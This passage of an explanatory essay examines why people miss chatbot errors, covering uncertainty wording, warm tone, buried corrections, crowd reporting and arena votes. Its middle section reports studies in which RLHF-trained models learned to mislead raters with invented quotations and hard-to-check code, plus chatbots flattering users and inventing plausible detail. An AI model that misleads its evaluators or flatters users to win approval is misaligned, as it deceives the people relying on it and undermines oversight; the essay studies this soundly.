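For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 per cent of the time on the exam questions and 78 per cent on the trivia. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer a higher chance of being correct only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

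People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because the models got about half of them wrong, probably far more than participants were used to. But it does not explain why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations, which began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave no reasons. Participants believed the answers more when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and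 57 per cent with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Participants in this experiment followed the wording of the answers even though it had nothing to do with the models' probabilities. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it gave a false reason to doubt this answer by adding that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

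Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, and found that participants' estimates were more accurate and that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use expressed uncertainty when it matches the model's probability and they notice it. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's medical survey mostly did not notice it. Even matched wording would not protect people from a wrong answer to which the model gives a high probability, because that answer would still begin with "I am sure".

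Doubting the model without knowing the subject did not help participants much either. They also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 per cent of the time.

All three models are obsolete. Newer ones get many more such questions right, but that does not give readers a better way to recognize the remaining errors.

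### Detail

An explanation can make people more confident in a wrong judgement. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with an AI explanation, some with retrieved passages and some with both. People without help had low confidence, which was appropriate because they were mostly guessing. Those with help generally had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. The time people took was only weakly correlated with their accuracy (about 0.1).

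A chatbot can add plausible detail to an error. In one round of questions, Oliveira and colleagues asked four chatbots about things that do not exist, including an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025. Gemini described the event and listed outcomes such as stronger AI regulation. It cited credible sources on topics that such a summit might have covered, so a reader who opened one might not have noticed that it never mentioned the summit.

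Another question was about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed. Gemini answered in 1,551 words and LeChat in 386, but Oliveira and colleagues say the quality did not increase in proportion to the length. LeChat's shorter answer was no safer, because it was based on the rules for flights and gave a wrong telephone number for the bus company.

The people who graded these answers often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency, but a clear, relevant and consistent answer can still be false. Only three people graded the answers, all members of the research team, and the questions and grading forms changed from round to round. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of denser tasks from that of tiredness or a new form.

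### Friendliness, trust and familiarity

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people rely on a chatbot's wrong answers even when they are free to check them. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with four options each. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 had already answered every question, three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could ask it more questions, click a button for a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

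The researchers randomly gave each participant either a neutral or a warm version of the chatbot. The warm version gave the same information but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. The estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore probably made people agree more in general, rather than making errors in particular harder to spot. Even the evidence for a general effect is weak (p = 0.077 for all answers together). The experiment may understate the effect, however, because participants already rated the neutral chatbot fairly warm (4.78 out of 7).

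Trust had a clearer effect. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The same was true of participants who said they were familiar with the topic. When the chatbot was wrong, a participant whose familiarity rating was one standard deviation higher had about 36 per cent lower odds of answering correctly.

This does not necessarily contradict the idea that knowledge helps people catch errors, because Yazan and colleagues did not test what participants knew. They asked participants to rate their familiarity with the topic on a seven-point scale after each question. By then, participants had read the chatbot's answer, which could have made the topic feel familiar. Those who had accepted the answer may also have felt more familiar because they thought they had got it right.

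One question, about which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, shows how real but incomplete knowledge could mislead someone. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Many people have heard that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal, so the wrong answer would have sounded right to them, but the question was about one individual animal. A general interest in dangerous animals could have made the error more convincing, though anyone who knew the tigress's story would have recognized it.

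Knowledge of chatbots did seem to help. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who rated their understanding of AI and chatbots more highly were more likely to answer correctly. This was also a self-rating, but participants gave it once, after the whole task, so any one answer is less likely to have influenced it.

Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on checking, so participants apparently saw no sign of which answers most needed it.

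Visiting more non-AI websites did not noticeably improve accuracy, possibly because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. Users who visited other AI tools were more accurate overall, but this link was not statistically significant when the first chatbot was wrong.

Before analysing the results, Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who had chosen the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove people who were rushing through a paid survey. But many people may also accept chatbot answers quickly in ordinary use, so reliance on wrong answers could be more common there than in the study.

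### Corrections that readers miss

Friendly wording can also hide a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines what happens when the user is wrong. The researchers put false statements from exam questions, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years, into requests for help. In some requests, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement. In others, a professor asked for academic papers. The researchers sent these requests to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

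The models challenged the false statement in 65.3 per cent of their replies. But the replies averaged nearly 47 lines, and the challenge usually took up only two or three of them. The challenge was often indirect, such as a remark that the statement was "an oversimplification". Overall, 29.4 per cent of replies mixed a challenge with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1 per cent. The praise or agreement tended to come first.

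In one study, 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese each rated the accuracy of five false statements on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading a model's reply to each statement. Depending on the group, the replies contained an explicit refutation, an indirect challenge, agreement followed by an indirect challenge, or only agreement. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers asked participants to pick three useful search terms from each reply.

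After reading an indirect challenge, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 28.7 per cent of the time, and German speakers 28.6 per cent. After a reply that explicitly refuted the statement, the figures were 46.7 and 43.8 per cent. Even then, readers did not call it inaccurate more than half the time. Some of them probably chose the middle of the scale, so they did not all believe the statement.

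Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by an indirect challenge changed the ratings significantly. The researchers had expected explicit refutation to work best. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 25 people per language, so the result may be due to chance.

Participants were looking for search terms and had no particular reason to check the statement, which may be why so many missed the correction. But a student who asks a chatbot for search terms is in the same position. The study is therefore probably better evidence about ordinary use than an experiment that asks people whether an answer is accurate.

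The researchers also tried starting the models' replies with "Wait a minute" and letting the models finish them. This made the models challenge false statements more often, but in some cases they also challenged true ones.

### How training on approval can make errors harder to see

Developers often train chatbots to give answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This training rewards correctness only as far as the raters can recognize it.

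Suppose raters compare the savings calculator that uses the wrong formula with a correct one, but test them only for a single year, when both show the right balance. Their ratings then don't reward the model for using the right formula, and if the wrong calculator has a nicer layout, the raters score it higher.

Raters can approve more of a chatbot's answers even when no more of them are correct. In a hypothetical example, half of the answers are right, and raters approve 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which is 55 per cent overall. Approval would rise to 64 per cent if the share of right answers rose to 68 per cent and nothing else changed. It would also rise to 64 per cent if half of the answers were still right but the wrong ones became convincing enough for raters to approve 48 per cent of them. The ratings do not distinguish between these two changes.

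In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the question, both answers, the model's argument and the text, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,750 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of one in that time.

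In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, the researchers knew the right answer, and the raters did not know whether the answer they were judging came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

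The results in the table are percentages, except for the rise in approval, which is in percentage points. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' errors before | Raters' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
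| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF in every case, but the models' answers were hardly more often correct. With the first reading model, raters made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin. They were not trying less hard, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

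Judging from the raters' comments, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before RLHF. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

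After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so raters had to rely more on their own tests. On one problem, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests and the later program passed 26.8 per cent. But the later program passed every test the rater wrote, while the earlier one was structured in a way that made its mistake easy to find.

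Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. The models then got more answers right, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This supports the idea that the imperfect reward, rather than training itself, caused most of the problem.

### Criticism of the experiment

Flaws in the training probably exaggerated these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that during training the reading model was given only the beginning of each text. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the text. The reading model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward models could not recognize it but could still reward an argument that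 sounded good.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, accuracy barely rose above chance. But the original pattern of the reward rising while accuracy fell did not return, so the missing text was not its only cause.

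They did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with human raters, but they found that the training had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read.

The programming result is still the more believable of the two, because the reward was close to what the raters did. But it comes from ten students judging a small model, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It shows that training on approval can make errors harder to spot, but not how often this happens in current chatbots, whose developers use much larger models and may reward correctness in other ways.

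*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in the language of the answers. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent. In a test set called Marketplace, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). A reader who checked each sentence for falsehoods would miss the paltering, just as they would miss an omission. However, the increase in misleading language does not necessarily mean that more people were misled.

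Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products because of feedback from users rather than paid raters. A paid rater may at least have the source text, some training and time to check. A user who asks a question because he does not know the answer can judge only how convincing the response sounds, much like the reward model that never saw the text.

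## Why does a larger crowd not make up for missing knowledge?

A larger crowd does not make up for missing knowledge when the crowd votes, because people who do not know the subject can outvote those who do. Size can help when the task is to find an error and someone is able to confirm the report. One user may miss a convincing error, but popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, including pharmacists, lawyers and programmers, and if enough people see the error, somebody will probably recognize it.

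### How many reports an error gets

The expected number of reports of an error is the number of people who see it, times the share who recognize it as wrong, times the share of that group who report it.

Suppose that a million people see a plain arithmetic slip and another million see the wrong answer about simvastatin. Thirty per cent recognize the slip and 0.1 per cent recognize the drug error. In both groups, 1 per cent of those who recognize the error report it. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

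- Arithmetic slip: 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 3,000 reports
- Drug error: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 reports

The drug error would need 300 million viewers to get as many reports as the slip. A developer that fixed the most-reported errors first would fix the slip before the far more dangerous drug error. Making errors easier to report would not change this order. If twice as many people reported the errors they recognized, the developer would get 6,000 reports of the slip and 20 of the drug error.

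People who recognize a dangerous error may be more willing to report it. Even if they were ten times as willing, the drug error would get 100 reports, a thirtieth as many as the slip.

The number of people who see an error is also easy to overestimate. A million readers of a newspaper see the same misprint, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. A million people see the simvastatin error only if a million people ask a question that produces it. If the chatbot makes a mistake only once, only the person who asked can report it.

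### People who ask and people who know

People who know that simvastatin and clarithromycin are dangerous together seldom need to ask about the combination, so they are underrepresented among those who see the wrong answer. If 0.1 per cent of the public know of the danger and they are a tenth as likely to ask as everyone else, only about 0.01 per cent of the people who see the wrong answer can recognize it, and the expected number of reports falls from ten to one.

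This selection is probably weaker for other uses. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 ChatGPT users in 2024. Most of them could judge an answer's accuracy when they knew the subject, and others relied on outside checks. One participant, asked about recognizing bias, said "I usually ask about things I'm proficient with." The participants used ChatGPT mainly for writing tasks such as emails, essays and cover letters. A woman who asks for an email to her landlord knows what she wants to tell him, so she can judge most of the result herself, but she probably can't judge an answer about the law on her deposit.

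The interviews do not show how often people ask about things they do not know. Gaba and colleagues interviewed only 25 people, mostly in their twenties, and recruited many of them through university mailing lists and workplace chat groups.

Some people also test the chatbot with questions they already know the answer to. Suppose 100 pharmacists did this with the simvastatin question, 90 of them recognized the error, and half of those reported it. The developer would get 45 reports, more than four times as many as from the million viewers in the first example.

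### When one competent person is enough

The best argument for a large crowd is that it can find an error even if almost nobody in it can recognize it. Let *q* be the chance that any one viewer recognizes an error and reports it. For the drug error in the first example, *q* is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. If the viewers act independently, the chance that none of *n* viewers reports the error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

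| People who see the drug error | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

With a million viewers, someone will almost certainly report the error, even though 999 in every 1,000 notice nothing. The crowd's average knowledge matters much less here than whether someone in it knows the answer. Chris Rudge discovered the invented book in the Deloitte report, and the number of other readers who had missed it made no difference.

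Programmers have long made this argument for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Eric Raymond, in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, put it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel. An extra tester may have the knowledge or habits that make a difficult bug easy for her. More users also use a program in more ways, and so run into more of its faults. Torvalds pointed out that one person often finds a problem and another understands it, and he thought finding it was the harder part.

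Raymond gives two explanations for the law. The better one, which matches the formula, is that one tester's knowledge will happen to fit the problem. The other is the "Delphi effect", in which the average of many opinions is more reliable than one opinion picked at random. Debugging does not depend on an average, because the project can fix a fault that one tester finds and 999 miss.

Linux also tended to attract unusually knowledgeable contributors. Raymond notes that they were not a random sample, but people interested enough to learn how the software worked, look for a solution and produce a fix that seemed reasonable. People who ask a chatbot about their medicines, by contrast, often do so because they know little about the subject.

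By this formula, a large crowd helps much less when there are many different errors. A million viewings of one drug error would almost certainly produce a report. If those viewings are spread evenly over 1,000 different errors, each error gets 1,000 viewings and has a 1 per cent chance of being reported. The crowd would then report only about ten of the 1,000 errors.

### Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers announced a serious flaw, named Heartbleed, in the free program OpenSSL. Half a million websites used the program to encrypt their connections. An attacker could send a website a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive extra data from the server's memory, which could include passwords. Heartbleed became the standard counterexample to Linus's Law.

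According to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), an unpaid volunteer introduced the Heartbleed bug in 2011 and a consultant approved the update. Thousands of large companies used the code before Neel Mehta of Google's security team discovered the bug around 21 March 2014. Researchers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently about two weeks later. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* describes Heartbleed as a turning point for Linus's Law, but maintains that code open to the public gets better review than code that only ten employees can see.

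Schneier on Security describes the mistake as one that should have been obvious in retrospect, and says that none of those companies took the time to review the code after its release. If that is right, the error went unnoticed because hardly anyone read the code, not because competent readers kept missing it. Millions of people used OpenSSL every day, but their connections worked normally, so they couldn't detect the flaw by using it.

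Heartbleed is not evidence against the formula, because *n* is the number of people who see the error, not the number who use the product. It does count against Raymond's claim that a large enough group will find almost every problem quickly. Security specialists eventually found the bug, and more users of the same kind would not have helped.

The person who asks a chatbot a question usually reads at least some of the answer, but often cannot tell whether it is correct.

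### When the crowd votes

Developers and public ranking sites often count opinions instead of looking for a single good report. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a majority is likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his result and later versions.

Suppose a group votes on whether an answer is right or wrong. Each voter has the same probability *p* of judging correctly, and the votes are independent. If *p* is more than one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The votes are like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The bias may not show in a few tosses, but over many it almost certainly will. If *p* is less than one half, the coin is biased towards the error, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

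| Voters | Majority is right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority is right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

The error determines which column applies. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, 76.5 per cent of participants called the bad advice about heartburn inaccurate, so a vote among 101 similar people would almost certainly have rejected it. Participants in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues called 87 per cent of the low-accuracy GPT-3 answers valid. That figure is an average over 30 answers, so a vote might have rejected a few of them but would have approved most.

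A few experts in the crowd may not change the result. Suppose that 11 pharmacists, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, vote on the simvastatin answer. Their majority would practically never be wrong. If 90 laypeople join the vote, each with a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about one time in five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that adding less competent members lowers a group's average competence but also gives the group more chances to cancel out individual mistakes. In this example, the loss of competence is much the larger effect.

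If each of the same 101 people could send a report, at least one pharmacist would almost certainly recognize the error and report it. The 90 laypeople could not cancel her report by disagreeing, though they could make it harder for the developer to know whom to believe.

### Shared misconceptions

Condorcet's result also depends on the voters' mistakes being independent, which voting in secret does not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they share the same evidence, concepts or distractions. People who judge a chatbot's answer all share at least one piece of evidence, the answer itself, and a convincing invented statistic in it can mislead all of them at once.

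People in a larger crowd may also share the same misconception, as participants probably did with the man-eater question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Asking more people who had heard the same thing about mosquitoes would not have made the wrong answer less tempting.

Suppose that on 70 per cent of questions, each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right. On the other 30 per cent, a common misconception reduces that chance to 30 per cent. A single voter is then right 58 per cent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who put 58 per cent into Condorcet's formula would expect a majority of 101 voters to be right about 95 per cent of the time, and a majority of a million voters almost always.

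A group of 101 voters would be right about 70 per cent of the time, because they would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. A million voters would also be right 70 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this limit in general terms. However large the group, its chance of being right cannot exceed the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

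Shared misconceptions limit a crowd's ability to find errors as well as its accuracy when voting. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a misconception prevents every viewer from recognizing an error, the chance that anyone correctly reports it cannot exceed 50 per cent, even with a billion viewers.

People can also share a mistake because they copied it from one another. Goldman uses probability theory to show why such agreement may be worthless as evidence. Suppose a novice is undecided about a claim and asks a friend, who believes 80 per cent of true claims of this kind and 20 per cent of false ones. If the friend believes the claim, it is 80 per cent likely to be true. If a second, equally reliable friend has reached the same conclusion independently, the probability rises to 94 per cent. But it stays at 80 per cent if the second friend simply repeats whatever the first one believes,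 or if he copies her only some of the time but is as likely to copy her false beliefs as her true ones. So if ten people all got their opinion from the same chatbot, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting opinions is often a bad way to choose between experts, but disputes the general principle that Goldman relies on. Someone who copies a source only after finding it reliable, for example, does give a novice some evidence about that source. But a person who has asked a chatbot once and believed the answer has not checked whether the chatbot is reliable.

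### Believing the right report

When somebody reports an error correctly, other people still have to believe the report. In the first example, ten people correctly report the simvastatin error. Suppose that another 1 per cent of viewers wrongly object to something else in the answer, perhaps because they think clarithromycin has to be taken with milk. If 1 per cent of those who object report it, the developer gets about 100 wrong reports and ten correct ones. The assumption is plausible, since participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey called accurate advice inaccurate 14 per cent of the time.

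A pharmacist could sort the 110 reports in an afternoon, but an employee with no medical training would face what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem, in which a layperson has to choose between two people who both claim to know. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson can use, and most are weaker when one of the two is a chatbot.

- **The arguments.** A novice who cannot follow the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater knowledge, but he warns that quick, smooth replies can come from coaching. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to any objection, whether or not it is right.
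- **Agreement from other experts.** Ten reports that name the same interaction are good evidence if they come from people who recognized it independently. They are much weaker if they all follow one social media post.
- **Credentials.** A report from a pharmacist deserves more weight than one from an anonymous user, but the employee has to be able to confirm that she is a pharmacist.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies had paid for. Most people who report a chatbot error have nothing to gain, which counts in their favour. It does not show that they are right.
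- **Track records.** Goldman thinks these may be the novice's best evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction or a repair after the event even if they could not have made it themselves.

Goldman illustrates track records with a solar eclipse predicted for 22 April 2130 in Santa Fe. Today only someone with the right knowledge can tell whether the prediction is correct, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it is. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses gives laypeople good reason to believe her next prediction.

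A chatbot's track record is harder to use. Users can see that it is right about things they can check, such as opening hours, and may reasonably start to trust it. But its accuracy on those things is little evidence of how often it is right about drug interactions. Many of its medical answers are credence goods, so users can never check them the way they can check an eclipse prediction once the date arrives.

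A good report can save the employee from having to choose between experts. If a report says only "You must not take these together", he has to decide whether to believe its writer or the chatbot. If it also quotes the warning from the simvastatin leaflet, he can look it up and see, without medical training, that it contradicts the chatbot's "yes". Confirming an error is often much easier than finding it, especially when the error is an omission, because someone who has read the report knows what to look for. This is a strong point in favour of crowds, but it applies only to errors that a readable and reliable source can settle. It would not help much if a lawyer reported that a chatbot had left out her best argument.

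### What skilled non-experts can find out

People who lack the knowledge to judge an answer can look things up, so the share who recognize an error can change. Rein and colleagues measured how much looking things up helps with very hard questions when they released GPQA in 2023, a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts who wrote the questions tried to make them impossible to answer with a web search.

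*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results of a test in which highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34 per cent of the questions right, although they could use the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after correcting for mistakes discovered later.

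The non-experts were intelligent, had time and tried hard, so the gap of about 30 percentage points is good evidence that searching cannot always replace knowledge of a field. But Rein and colleagues chose questions for which searching would fail. Most questions people ask chatbots are easier to look up, and the simvastatin leaflet, for instance, is easy to find. GPQA also required people to choose an answer, whereas a chatbot user has to judge the answer the chatbot gave, which may be easier or harder.

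A vote could in principle be more accurate than the individual voters, because with four options the right answer can come first with far less than half the votes. If 34 per cent of non-experts chose the right answer to every question and the rest split evenly between the three wrong ones, a large independent crowd would nearly always put the right answer first. But 34 per cent is an average, and on some questions a tempting wrong answer may attract more votes than the right one. On 198 of the 448 questions, both experts who checked the question got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong. More non-experts would help with those questions only if their wrong answers were spread across the wrong options.

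When GPQA was released, GPT-4 got 39 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. The best current models score far above both the non-experts and the experts. A non-expert who asks a current model is therefore much more likely to get the right answer than one who spent half an hour searching the web in 2023.

This progress also makes a correct objection harder to believe. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, an expert is right 65 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the model is right in 31.5 per cent of cases (0.90 × 0.35), and only the expert is right in 6.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.65). When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the model about five times out of six. An employee who knew only these figures would be sensible to side with the model, but he would then reject all the expert's correct objections. To do better, he would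 have to look at the expert's reasons or evidence.

### Is the claim true by definition?

A sceptic could object that this arithmetic supports a truism. If "people who can judge an error" means "people who would catch it", then a crowd catches only the errors that somebody in it can judge, and no observation could show otherwise.

The objection succeeds against that wording, but the claim becomes testable if researchers measure people's knowledge separately, for example by asking them whether simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together before they see the chatbot's answer. People who lack the knowledge could then still catch the error by searching for the leaflet, asking a friend who is a nurse, or noticing that the answer contradicts itself. Court cases have shown that this can work well. An office assistant who knows no aviation law can discover that *Varghese* does not exist.

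A crowd can expose an error that none of its members recognizes. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, and a pattern in many reports can reveal a danger that no single patient or doctor could have seen. Reports could expose bad chatbot advice in the same way if enough people described both the harm and the advice. But people would have to connect the two, and the man with bromide poisoning told his doctors about his diet experiment only as he recovered.

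The remaining empirical claim is that, for some harmful errors, few of the people who see them know enough to recognize them, and neither the number of people nor the help they can get makes up for this. Researchers could test this with errors that experts had already confirmed, some that anyone could recognize and others that only specialists could. They would count the correct reports of each kind per thousand viewings. If the specialist errors received about as many as the others, the claim would be wrong.

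The existing evidence mostly supports the claim. GPQA shows a large gap between experts and non-experts on questions chosen for their difficulty. But in small studies of programmers by Kabir and colleagues and of doctors by Krichevsky and colleagues, participants with more expertise did not consistently catch more errors. Professional experience is therefore only a rough guide to whether someone knows the fact needed to recognize a particular error.

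## What do public votes, flags and challenges record?

Once a chatbot is released, visitors to chatbot arenas vote for the better of two answers, users flag answers they think are wrong, and participants in public challenges try to provoke errors. All three could miss the wrong answer about simvastatin. A voter may prefer it to a badly written correct answer, the patient has no reason to flag it, and a contestant who doesn't know that the two medicines interact will not think to ask about them.

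### Votes and presentation

The French government runs a chatbot arena called Compar:IA. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and can continue the conversation before voting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the visitor had picked a winner. They studied how an answer's look and wording relate to its chance of winning.

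They used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such votes into a ranking. It gives each chatbot a strength, and the difference between two strengths sets the odds that one beats the other. Zilinskas and colleagues added the differences in presentation between the two answers:

log odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + sum of (weight of each feature × difference in that feature)

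The features include length, the number of lists and the amount of bold text. The equation also includes each chatbot's strength, so the weights do not simply reflect a habit of the most popular chatbots, such as using a lot of bold text.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 per cent higher odds of winning when the equation included only formatting. Between evenly matched chatbots, that means a 54 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. The 19 per cent figure fell to 11 once the researchers added length, vocabulary and sentence structure to the equation. In that version, longer answers had 8.3 per cent higher odds of winning, and answers with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8 per cent higher odds. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the separate figures for these features are rough.

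Length mattered most among short answers, where an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6 per cent higher odds, compared with 6.3 per cent among long answers. Perhaps the extra text in a short answer often contains something the visitor wanted to know, while a long answer already contains enough of what they wanted.

Bold text was more closely linked to winning in health (36.0 per cent higher odds) and law (43.9 per cent) than on average (22.3 per cent). Few visitors can check answers on these subjects, so they may rely more on presentation. But science and technology answers, which are no easier for laypeople to check, were slightly below average at 20.9 per cent. The estimates for the smaller subjects are also uncertain.

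The link was also much weaker when visitors had sent more than one message before voting. In the fuller version of the equation, bold text went with 15.8 per cent higher odds after one message and 3.1 per cent higher odds after two or more. Visitors who sent more messages had seen more of what each model could do, but they had also chosen to continue, and may have had different questions or aims from those who stopped after one.

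This evidence doesn't prove that bold text wins votes, because better answers may also be better organized. Putting a warning to stop taking simvastatin in bold, for example, would improve an answer. An arena would have to show visitors the same words with and without formatting to separate the two explanations.

Compar:IA's website adjusts its ranking for length and formatting by default, which can move a model many places. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th on raw votes and first after the adjustment, while Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th. Such adjustments may not make a ranking more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with seven tests of ability, including mathematics and programming. Their raw ranking agreed slightly better with every test than their ranking adjusted for formatting did, but the differences could be due to chance.

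The raw ranking correlated fairly well (0.75 across 32 models) with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions that hardly any of the visitors could have answered. The votes can track these scores because a model that is good at chemistry also tends to be good at writing recipes and letters, which visitors can judge. A developer can therefore learn from votes which of two models is better overall without learning of any particular error in either.

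Votes are least informative about errors that both models make. If both answers wrongly tell the patient to keep taking simvastatin, he may vote for the clearer one, and his vote will not record the error.

For their 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style, and their factual accuracy had not improved. Although the models are long obsolete, the experiment remains a clear example of raters mistaking style for knowledge, because the researchers measured both ratings and accuracy.

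### A case where voters and a fact-checker disagreed

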